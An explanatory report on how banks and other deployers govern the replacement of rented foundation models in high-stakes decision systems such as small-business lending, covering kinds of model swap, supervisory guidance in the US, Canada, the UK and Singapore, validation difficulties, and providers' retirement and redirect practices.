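# Governing the replacement of foundation models in high-stakes decision systems

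## What a foundation model swap is

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on which developers build many applications. Organisations now use these models in systems that decide on credit, insurance claims and suspected fraud. Many pay another company to run the model, and their software sends it each case over the internet. That company can retire the model, alter it or release a better one, which can leave the organisation with a different model in a system it built and tested around the old one.

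A swap is any change after which a decision system uses a different foundation model, or a version of the same model that behaves differently. The decision system consists of the model, the prompt (the written instructions that accompany each case), the data sources, the rules, the software and the human reviewers that together produce a decision. A loan applicant, for example, sees only the system's output. A swap replaces the model, and much of the difficulty comes from how much the other parts depended on the old one.

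The provider makes or hosts the foundation model. The deployer uses it to make decisions and is responsible for them. The maker and the host can be different companies. Microsoft's cloud, for example, sells access to models that OpenAI and Anthropic make. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A bank that builds a lending system on a rented model can therefore be both the provider and the deployer of that system. Using "provider" only for the company that makes or hosts the foundation model is simpler, and it distinguishes the party that changes the model from the party that has to adapt to the change.

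### An invented bank

This report uses an invented bank as its example throughout. The bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month from small businesses. A rented language model reads each one and recommends approving it, declining it or referring it to staff. Approvals and declines take effect without human review. A change in 1% of the recommendations would affect 100 businesses a month. The bank discovers bad approvals much later, through missed payments, but may never discover bad declines, because it does not find out whether the businesses it turned away would have repaid.

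Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles*, a guide for software architects, lists the parts of a system that may have to change when a new model is adopted: the model itself, its settings, the prompt, the surrounding software logic, the data supplied to it and sometimes the hardware. The bank fitted most of these parts of its loan system to the old model, some of them unintentionally.

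- The prompt sets out the lending policy and gives worked cases. It also contains sentences that staff added one at a time to correct particular mistakes, such as counting a one-off grant as regular income. Another model may make different mistakes.
- The settings control how much randomness enters the output and how long an answer may run.
- The retrieval software selects passages from the applicant's accounts and the bank's credit policy to place before the model. Engineers chose the number and length of passages that the old model handled well.
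- The output reader expects a recommendation and reasons in one exact format and passes them to the loan records.
- The instruction on when to refer a case went through several wordings, until the number of referrals matched what the credit team could get through.
- The reviewers know the old model's habits and look first for the slips they have seen before.

The application form, the credit bureau reports and the fixed rules outside the model, such as a ceiling on loan size, stay the same in a swap because they do not depend on which model is running.

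If the invented bank had fine-tuned its model, meaning trained it further on the bank's own past cases, it would have had to repeat that training on the replacement. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined the code changes that programmers published on GitHub when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Projects that relied on a prompt alone added a median of 6 lines, while fine-tuned projects added nearly 700, though there were only 62 of them.

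Lines of code are a poor measure of the work a bank would face, though, because most of the projects just replaced the old model's name with the new one. Time spent is a better measure. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model version the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure.

### Why it is unlike a software upgrade

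Most software depends on libraries, packages of code that other people wrote. A team can keep the same version of a library for years, and it will behave the same way. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that a rented model offers no such guarantee. The provider can withdraw it, and every request fails from the shutdown date.

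A deployer that runs its own copy of a model avoids this. According to Microsoft's guide, such a deployer keeps full control and never has to update, but must run the infrastructure itself.

The more awkward difference is that a rented model's behaviour can change while its interface, the agreed form in which software sends a request and receives an answer, stays exactly the same. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), distinguishes between "API stability and behavioral stability". In its documentation on model versions, Microsoft describes the interface version as the contract between the customer's code and the model, and says that an update to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) need not change that contract. OpenAI's *API Overview* promises to avoid breaking changes to the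 interface where reasonably possible, but warns that the way models respond to prompts may change from one dated version to the next.

In the loan system, this means that a business the old model would have approved is declined, even though the application is sent in the usual form, the recommendation is well-formed, and the logs show no errors.

Sometimes the interface does change, which is the easier case because something visibly breaks. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) warns developers moving to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model does not accept a custom temperature (the usual setting for randomness) or return log probabilities (its numerical estimates of how likely each piece of its output was). A deployer that used log probabilities as a rough measure of confidence, and sent low-scoring cases to a human, would need another way to choose those cases.

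A new model can also fail to follow the required output format. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes a swap at the software company Verint, in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team dropped two candidate models because neither could reliably follow the XML format the product required.

A swap also changes every task at once. The bank's model extracts figures from accounts, judges whether a business plan is plausible, applies the lending policy, decides whether to refer the case to a human and writes out its reasons. Unless the bank splits the work between two models, it cannot adopt the replacement's better reading of accounts and keep the old model's judgement on referrals. Badagi and colleagues describe a prompt as a behavioural specification and the model as its interpreter. Every prompt therefore needs testing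 again after a swap, even if its wording hasn't changed. They add that a single query in a business application often passes through several model calls, such as a safety check, a classification step and a formatting step, each with its own prompt.

Microsoft's guide nevertheless treats foundation models as "versioned dependencies", much like code libraries. The comparison is sound for record-keeping. A deployer should know which version is running and which prompt and settings it tested with that version, and should keep all three together. The comparison is weaker as a guide to testing. A library's release notes can list the functions that changed, and a programmer can check the code that uses them. Nobody can write such a list for a foundation model, because neither the provider nor the bank knows in advance which applications will come out differently.

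### The kinds of swap

| Kind of swap | Who decides | Warning to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced by retirement | The provider | A published date, two weeks to a year ahead |
| Chosen for quality | The deployer | Its own timetable, until the old model retires |
| Chosen for price or speed | The deployer | The same |
| Change of provider | Usually the deployer | Its own timetable, less the time for contracts and vetting |
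| Unannounced change behind the same name | The provider | None, or a note when the change takes effect |
| Automatic switching between models | Routing software, within settings the deployer accepted | Often none; the response may name the model |

A deployment setting can determine what happens when a model version is retired. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments upgrade as soon as a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. If customers opt out and do nothing, their system stops working on the retirement date. The other two settings keep the system running, but on a version the customer may never have tested. That is probably better than an outage for a shop's chatbot but arguably worse for the loan system, because an outage is obvious within minutes, while 10,000 applications a month can pass through an untested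 model without anyone noticing. Microsoft's architecture guide advises customers to turn off automatic upgrades in production.

The deployer has more freedom when it changes models for quality, though frequent releases put some pressure on it to switch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Price is at least as strong a pressure. GPT-6 Luna, released on the same day as GPT-6 Sol, costs a twentieth as much as Sol for the same amount of text. OpenAI had cut the price of the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after that model's release. Speed matters when a customer or a member of staff is waiting for the answer.

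A swap can have more than one motive. Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku because the model was nearing retirement, but it also took the chance to move most of the work to a cheaper and faster model from another maker. Casey and colleagues add that the old model may be unavailable in a new region or perform poorly in a new language, reasons that a bank operating in one country might overlook. They estimate that the cycle of retirement and replacement takes roughly a year, so even a deployer that never chooses to swap will have to do it regularly.

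Of all model swaps, a change of provider requires the most work outside the model itself. Verint considered only models that had passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, and many had not. This extra work may partly explain why provider changes are uncommon. In Kim's study, only 8% of the projects that named their new model moved to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. These were open-source projects, and a bank with a procurement department might switch even less readily.

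A provider can change a model without changing its name. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of an AI governance framework from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists some of the ways this happens. The provider may retrain the model, edit the hidden instructions that accompany every request, alter default settings, or store the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Any of these can change the output for identical input.

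Such a change may well be an improvement. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fix would have been a swap for a bank that used either model to read scanned accounts, though the bank would probably have welcomed it.

Providers intentionally change which model some other names refer to. OpenAI's "chat-latest" always points to a recent ChatGPT model, and the company repointed it in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A deployer can avoid these changing names by requesting a fixed version, identified by date, that the provider promises not to alter until it retires the model.

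Automatic switching is the most extreme kind of swap, because the model can differ from one case to the next. Microsoft sells a router, a small machine-learning model that reads each prompt and forwards it to one of a pool of models based on expected quality, cost and speed. Different models could process applications from two similar businesses that apply in the same hour. Microsoft also changes the pool. In August 2026 InfoQ reported that it had added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models. Customers on the default configuration received the new pool without redeploying, while those who had restricted the router to a chosen subset did not receive the additions.

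The router guarantees room for only as much text as fits in the smallest context window among its models, so adding a model with a smaller window can cause long applications to fail, even if that model never handles them.

Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so a deployer can reconstruct what happened. Microsoft recommends calling one model directly when a workflow needs the same model every time, as lending seems to. Many deployers without a router have a simpler form of automatic switching, a fallback model that answers when the main one is slow, unavailable or retired. Each use of the fallback is a swap, even if it lasts only ten minutes.

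### The vocabulary of the banks

Banks were making lending decisions with statistical models long before language models existed, and they have settled terms for the risks.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, whose 2026 revision excludes generative AI, counts only financial consequences for the bank. In the loan example, businesses that the bank wrongly declines are harmed too. A swap can lead to wrong use even when the replacement is an excellent model, because the bank designed its prompt and review process around a different one.

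Validation means checking that a model is fit for its stated use, normally before the bank first relies on it. Revalidation repeats all or part of that check after a change. Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get the model changed. At the invented bank, effective challenge cannot come from an engineer who wants the cheaper model or from a junior analyst whose objections the head of lending can ignore.

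Materiality is how much depends on a model or on a change to it, and it determines how much scrutiny each receives. Bank supervisors judge it by size, such as the value of the loans or the number of customers affected, and by purpose. The loan model rates high on both. The size of an edit does not show how material it is, since a swap that changes one line of a configuration file can alter the recommendation on any of the 10,000 monthly cases.

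A challenger model is an alternative that a bank tests alongside the model in use to compare the two. *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), adds that a challenger can stand in temporarily while the bank fixes problems with the main model. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) notes that a retired model may become a challenger. A bank can do this with a scorecard it owns, but it loses access to a rented model once the provider shuts it down. It therefore has to run any comparison that needs new answers from the old model before that date.

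## What bank model rules require, and whether they fit foundation models

Much of the banks' vocabulary comes from supervisory guidance, in which regulators describe sound practice without making law. The main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with guidance that leaves out generative AI. SR 11-7 dealt with changes to models more directly than its successor does, and much of the argument about language models in banks concerns its methods.

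### The guidance of 2011

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be based on judgement, but the output had to be quantitative. A credit-scoring system clearly fits this definition, but a language model that returns the word "decline" and a paragraph of reasons is a harder case. In a footnote, SR 11-7 also asked banks to apply rigorous controls to qualitative methods outside the definition, so a bank could not avoid controls by arguing that its system was not a model.

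Validation had three elements, which are easiest to see in a conventional scorecard that adds up points for a borrower's characteristics.

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design. Reviewers ask why the developers chose these characteristics, whether the data resemble the bank's own customers, and how far the score moves when one input changes slightly.
- Ongoing monitoring concerns the model in daily use. Staff check that the inputs are accurate, compare the scores with those of another model, and look at how often loan officers override them.
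- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with events, such as the expected and actual share of borrowers who missed payments. In back-testing, its best-known form, the bank uses a period that the developers did not draw on when they built the model.

The agencies expected people without a stake in the result to do this work, or at least to review it critically. They were wary of relying on the business unit that used the model, because users rarely question an output that works in their favour.

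Under SR 11-7, banks were to validate material changes before using them and to review every model at least once a year. If a variation of a model needed its own validation, banks were to list it as a separate model. Only approved people could alter the code, and banks were to log every alteration.

For purchased models, the agencies expected the bank to obtain the vendor's test results and a description of the model's limitations, and then to validate its own use of the product. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the output) and on benchmarking against other models. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor's model became unavailable.

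Under these rules, the invented bank would need to treat the new language model as a material change, validate it on loan applications before relying on it, and have another model ready in case the provider withdrew the new one.

### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), jointly with the OCC and the FDIC. The OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk the same day. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

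SR 26-2 defines materiality as exposure (how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output) plus purpose. The agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risk. Inherent risk depends on the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs. A bank judges overall model risk by weighing both inherent risk and materiality.

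When the invented bank swaps models, exposure and purpose stay the same, because the system still processes 10,000 applications a month for the same reason. Only the inherent risk changes. The bank would be right to keep treating the loan system as highly material, but exposure and purpose don't measure the size of this particular change, and SR 26-2 has no other measure that does.

The three parts of validation remain, but banks have more latitude on conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that for some models, measuring interpretability (how far people can trace an output to its causes) or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory. They no longer set a yearly minimum or explicitly instruct banks to validate material changes before implementing them. The frequency and scope of changes are now among several factors that influence when and how a bank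 validates a model.

The agencies' passage on vendor models acknowledges that a bank may never see the code, data or methodology behind a product. The law firm Orrick's commentary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), interprets the passage as applying the principles even where a bank cannot validate the vendor's model or get the information it asks for. Sound practice still includes learning what the bank can about the model's design, development data and performance, monitoring its results, and documenting and evaluating any customisation. The loan system's prompt, with its added sentences about one-off grants, is such a customisation. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, describes the new expectations for vendor models as streamlined. The new expectations no longer mention a plan for losing the vendor's model, which is the part of the old text that a deployer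 of a rented model needs most.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against breaches of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management.

According to a footnote, SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves the bank responsible for choosing suitable governance and controls for any tool outside the guidance. The invented bank therefore still has to decide how to check a replacement model, but SR 26-2 does not provide the answer. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the lack of definitive guidance does not remove a bank's obligation to face the risks.

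By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for guidance, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

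### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). After a recent executive order, the OCC adopted "super intelligence" as its name for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection, among other uses. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

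Its sixteen components range from governance and testing to vendor risk and resilience. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that several are relevant to replacing a model. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again when a material change occurs. It may then restate what the system is for, which data it can reach and when a human has to step in. It may also need to review its privacy checks when the model or provider changes. The OCC considers some model risk principles instructive for these systems, but it allows banks to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work because outputs vary and third parties continuously update the models.

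The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

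Under that approach, the invented bank's system ranks high whichever model it uses, because its approvals and declines take effect without human review. Switching to a more capable model would not by itself move the system to a lower tier, but having staff check the declines might.

The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). A bank would still be unwise to ignore it because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it indicates what examiners may consider. A bank that has just changed the model behind its lending decisions can probably expect questions about reassessment.

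### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada's guideline comes closest to a rule for replacing models. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies to insurers as well as banks. It defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes data to generate results. The results need not be numbers, so the definition covers the loan system.

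OSFI expects banks to review a model when it is modified, including when its algorithms, parameters or supporting operational components change. Monitoring should cover changes in external dependencies, and OSFI gives a version update as an example. Institutions should also define criteria for material modifications and plan for a model becoming unavailable. These expectations also apply to vendors' models, and the inventory has to record each model's version and dependencies. A bank with such an inventory could at least find every system affected by a retirement notice.

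The British regulators do not plan AI-specific rules for finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, they think existing frameworks already apply to AI, including SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk. Those principles apply only to UK-incorporated firms with permission to calculate regulatory capital using their own models, so they do not cover smaller lenders without that permission or the UK branches of foreign banks.

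Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods of the Bank of England set out the official view of AI in a letter to ministers, which TLT's *Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI innovation* dates to 1 April 2026. Financial Institutions News reports that the 2023 principles suit any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, in response to concerns such as the risks of third-party models. The regulators intend to build on the principles, but their only change so far in 2026 appears to be a clarification in the Bank of England's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a package of low-impact amendments.

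The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines have the widest scope. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even when a third party developed or operates it. The invented bank therefore could not blame the provider for a wrongful decline.

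The Authority's 2025 proposal let institutions decide which changes were significant enough to require revalidation, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*. That is sensible, but it lets a team in a hurry call its own change insignificant. The requirements come in two stages, which Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* tracks. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that the Authority will consult on further guidance for agentic AI in 2027.

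| Text | Status in December 2026 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, United States | Current since April 2026; not enforceable | Excluded |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54, United States | Current since November 2026; for examiners | Covered |
| E-23, Canada | Final; takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Covered as AI |
| SS1/23, United Kingdom | In effect since 17 May 2024, for firms with approved capital models | Regulators say existing rules apply to AI |
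| Singapore guidelines | Final; oversight and risk systems from 7 October 2027, life-cycle controls from 7 October 2028 | Covered |

### The argument over fit

The case for applying bank practice to language models is that its principles do not depend on the modeling technique. A bank does not need to know whether a model is a regression or a neural network to ask what it is for, how much depends on it, who has challenged it and whether its results were right. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, supported this view in September 2026. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), he argued that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

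The case against applying bank model rules to foundation models is that validation methods assume a certain kind of model. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, says the old assumption was that a model gives a stable, repeatable output for any defined input. Back-testing, sensitivity analysis and benchmarking all developed around that assumption. The head of AI at a large global bank said more bluntly, "You cannot validate a foundation model," in another Risk.net article, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*

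Banks' practices differed even while SR 11-7 was in force. Of the 13 banks Risk.net asked in 2026, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated large language models by default, according to its *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to do so based on the level of risk. Most banks had avoided validating Microsoft's assistant Copilot by classing it as a productivity tool. The sample is small, and the answers do not show whether validation caught faults that other controls would have missed.

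Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, answered the objection in a March 2026 paper in the *Journal of Operational Risk*. Sharma agrees that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but proposes that banks formally classify each generative AI system and the applications built on it as models and validate them before deployment. Sharma based the recommendation on tests but withheld the results as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method worked.

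The two sides are partly arguing about different things, the general-purpose model and a bank's particular use of it. Nobody can show that the model is sound for every possible question, but a bank can measure how often one version, with one prompt and one set of retrieval settings, makes the right recommendation on small-business loans. Under SR 11-7, supervisors already expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product, and that check is more useful for a lending system anyway. Replacing the model invalidates the results, because they came from the old combination.

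### What carries over intact

The requirement for effective challenge applies to foundation models without change, although banks may find it harder to recruit people who can test a language model than people who can test a scorecard. Materiality also applies, because it depends on how a model is used.

Banks traditionally validated a model for a stated purpose, and they can still do this when one foundation model serves many uses. In its model inventory, a bank can list the loan, fraud and complaints systems as separate entries, note that all three depend on the same rented model, and validate each for its own purpose. Under both versions of the American guidance, banks should also consider aggregate risk, meaning anything that could damage several models at once. The retirement of a shared foundation model is a clear example.

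The workload does not transfer so easily. Risk.net describes banks facing hundreds if not thousands of new applications of language models. If a bank had 300 applications on one model and six months' notice of the model's retirement, it would have to revalidate eleven or twelve a week. British firms have raised a similar worry with their regulators. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports a suggestion from those discussions that existing approaches to model risk may not be sustainable as AI spreads. Such a bank could at least use the principle of matching scrutiny to materiality to decide where to begin. It could give the loan system a full validation and a tool that summarises meetings a brief check.

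### What needs adapting

Conceptual soundness is difficult to assess because the deployer cannot inspect the model. The hypothetical bank cannot see the weights, and would learn little about lending from them if it could. This difficulty is partly addressed by banks' experience with vendor models whose workings were secret, and by SR 26-2, which accepts benchmarking as a substitute for theory. The bank can also review everything it designed itself: the lending policy in the prompt, the choice of passages from the accounts, and the rule for referring a case to staff.

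The bank has to infer the foundation model's soundness from its behaviour. It can raise an applicant's turnover by 5%, reorder the documents or reword the business plan, and check whether the recommendation changes when it should and only then. A scorecard has perhaps twenty inputs to vary, but a loan file has no fixed number, so this kind of sensitivity analysis can reveal instability but can't prove there is none.

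The same model can give different recommendations on the same application from one run to the next. Suppose it approves a borderline application in nine runs out of ten and refers it to staff in the tenth. Two runs on that application will differ 18% of the time (1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18). If 500 of the bank's 10,000 monthly applications were like this, and the bank ran the same model twice on each, the recommendations would differ on about 90 of them. A validator who ran each application once through the old model and once through the new one would wrongly attribute these differences to the swap.

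The remedy is to run each file repeatedly and validate the distribution of answers. Banks have experience of this from simulation models, whose results also depend on random draws. With those models, the bank can usually store the random seed and reproduce a result exactly. A deployer of a rented model often has no such control, and with GPT-6 Astra it cannot set a custom temperature either. The bank can still measure how much the answers vary, but it may be unable to reproduce the run that led to a particular business being declined, so it has to record every answer when the model gives it.

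The greatest difficulty for lending is that outcomes arrive late. A business that borrows in January may not miss a payment until the following year, and by then the bank may have replaced the model that approved the loan. A back-test on mature loans would then accurately measure the performance of a model the bank no longer uses.

For models whose outcomes are slow to appear, SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures that begin soon after a model's introduction, but said they could not replace back-testing. A bank can eventually back-test a scorecard that stays in use for years, but a rented model may be replaced while the bank still has only the early measures. The bank will have to depend more on experienced lenders' judgements of the same files, and on running the new model on old applications whose outcomes are known. The problem is smaller for card fraud, because customers often report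 a fraudulent payment within weeks, so the bank can collect real outcomes while the model is still in use.

Sharma's proposals also need adapting for model swaps. Sharma calls human review "the single most important control" for risks such as hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, but no human reviews the invented bank's approvals and declines. Sharma also recommends a library of approved and validated prompts, but each approval lapses when the model behind the prompt changes.

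### What fails

Banks are expected to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change, but they cannot do this for the part of the system that the provider runs. A bank can lock its own prompt and settings and request a particular version, but the provider controls the weights and the serving software, and any log of changes to them belongs to the provider. A contract can require the provider to give notice of changes, but notice does not give the bank control over them.

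Two expectations about evidence also don't fit foundation models. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to obtain information about a vendor's development data and judge how well the data represented their own situation. A general-purpose model doesn't have development data for small-business lending the way a scorecard does, and even full disclosure of its training text would not show how well the model suits a particular bank's situation. OSFI expects institutions to keep a retired model for a period as a benchmark or fallback, but an institution that rents a model can keep only the answers it has stored. OSFI separately asks institutions to work out what else they need to do when a third party's model is retired.

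Scheduled reviews fail for a related reason. A yearly review made sense when a model stayed the same between reviews. A model that lasts about a year may be validated only before its first use, and the provider could alter it a week later. Canadian and American supervisors have moved towards reviews triggered by changes, which suit rented models much better. But such a review begins only if someone at the bank knows that the model has changed, and the provider may not have told them.

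## Model retirements, fixed versions and unannounced changes

Providers announce most retirements in their documentation and by email. A deployer that misses both usually finds out when its requests start to fail. With some hosts it may not find out at all, because those hosts send requests for the old model to a different one.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a model released for general use, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, and it gave no reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

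Even six months' notice can leave less than six months to test a replacement. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement on 11 June 2026 and set the shutdown for 11 December. The replacement it now recommends, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out at the end of September. A bank that began testing in June would have had to choose a different model, or start again with GPT-6.1 Sol with about ten weeks left.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. A deployer should check these dates before choosing a replacement. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, which it retired in April 2026, but the earliest retirement date for Haiku 4.5 was 15 October. Anthropic had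 not announced Haiku 4.5's retirement by early December, but a deployer that switched to it in April could count on it for only about six months.

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. For example, Anthropic's dates do not apply on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets its own. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives six months' notice for most models launched since 7 September 2026 and 45 days for the rest. For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months' notice, but warns that prices will rise after the first three months and that customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. A bank could therefore lose access to a fallback model it rarely uses. Sending the model a few test cases each week should prevent this.

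When Microsoft launches a model for general use, it sets a retirement date 18 months ahead. When that date comes, it upgrades standard deployments one region at a time. It warns that it may upgrade a region before customers there can deploy the new version separately, so a bank that must keep its data in that region might have no chance to test the new version there first.

A Canadian developer described a similar problem with Google's cloud in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a question on Google's forum. The developer wrote that the application's data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended replacements could process data only in the US, in the EU or globally. The old model's status was due to change in October 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that Gemini 3.8 Flash became available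 for processing in Canada on 9 November.

### When the old name leads to a new model

The clearest recent case of a model swap that a deployer could miss happened on the Gemini API, Google's other service for developers. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use, Google deprecated it and began answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's changelog has no earlier announcement of the change.

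Google has since done this repeatedly. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that Google gave 29 days' notice before sending Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. In September, Google had told users that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. From 15 December, Google will also send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on 13 October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google says existing integrations will keep working because the two models share an interface, but warns that Carbon may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which can make answers slower and more expensive.

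In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model, more than a month after the Gemini API had stopped using it. Two teams at one bank, one using Google Cloud and the other using the Gemini API, could therefore have requested Gemini 3.7 Flash and received answers from different models.

| Host | Notice for models in general use | What happens to requests afterwards |
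|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail |
| Google, Gemini API | Varied; none to 29 days for automatic switches in autumn 2026 | They fail or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft | Date set 18 months ahead at launch | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the deployment |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Access ends |

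Preview models, which providers release for early use, get less notice before retirement. OpenAI gives two weeks as an example. Google announced the retirement of Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days ahead, and afterwards the old name pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Notice periods also vary at smaller hosts such as Databricks, whose *AI models maintenance policy* allows 30 or 90 days.

### What a fixed version guarantees

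Providers promise not to alter a fixed version of a model. If a bank uses one and its results change, it can be more confident that the cause is something else, such as a new prompt or a different mix of applicants, than if it had used a name like "chat-latest".

The promise does not cover how long the version will last. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted about 29 months when it shuts down in January 2027. Claude Opus 4.5, whose version is dated November 2025, will have lasted less than 15 months.

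Deployers also cannot tell from a model's name whether its version is fixed. Users of "Gemini 3.7 Flash" got 3.8, even though the name includes a version number. Anthropic's recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have no date in their names. In May 2026 Google Cloud listed "gemini-2.5-pro" both as a stable version and as a name that would update automatically to the latest stable version. Deployers have to find out what the provider has promised about the exact model name in their code.

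Even a firm promise about a model does not cover the software that runs it or the services around it. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A bank that kept its test cases and prompts there could have lost the means of testing a replacement just when it needed them. OpenAI will also stop existing customers from starting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, and every fine-tuned model retires along with the model it came from. A bank that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would lose its model eight days later and could not train a successor in the same way.

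Settings can lose their effect too. Some banks set the temperature to zero to make answers more repeatable. Anthropic's newer models return an error when given a custom temperature, while Gemini 3.6 Flash on Google Cloud ignores it. A bank that moved to the Gemini model would receive no error and might still believe it had limited the randomness.

### What developers do when a model retires

Kim's September 2026 study of code changes on GitHub is the best evidence of how developers respond to retirements. Kim collected 22,555 changes from 17,703 projects and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Two researchers independently read 300 of the matches and judged that only 62% were moves away from the retired model. Others just updated a list or mentioned the model in passing. Kim therefore adjusted the main results for false matches.

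Kim measured timing using the 3,933 changes that concerned models already shut down. An estimated 82% of genuine migrations (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%) came after the shutdown date. In the unadjusted data, the median change came 39 days after shutdown. Popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones, and experience did not seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late changes was 73% for both the first retirement and later ones, although the later changes came sooner after shutdown.

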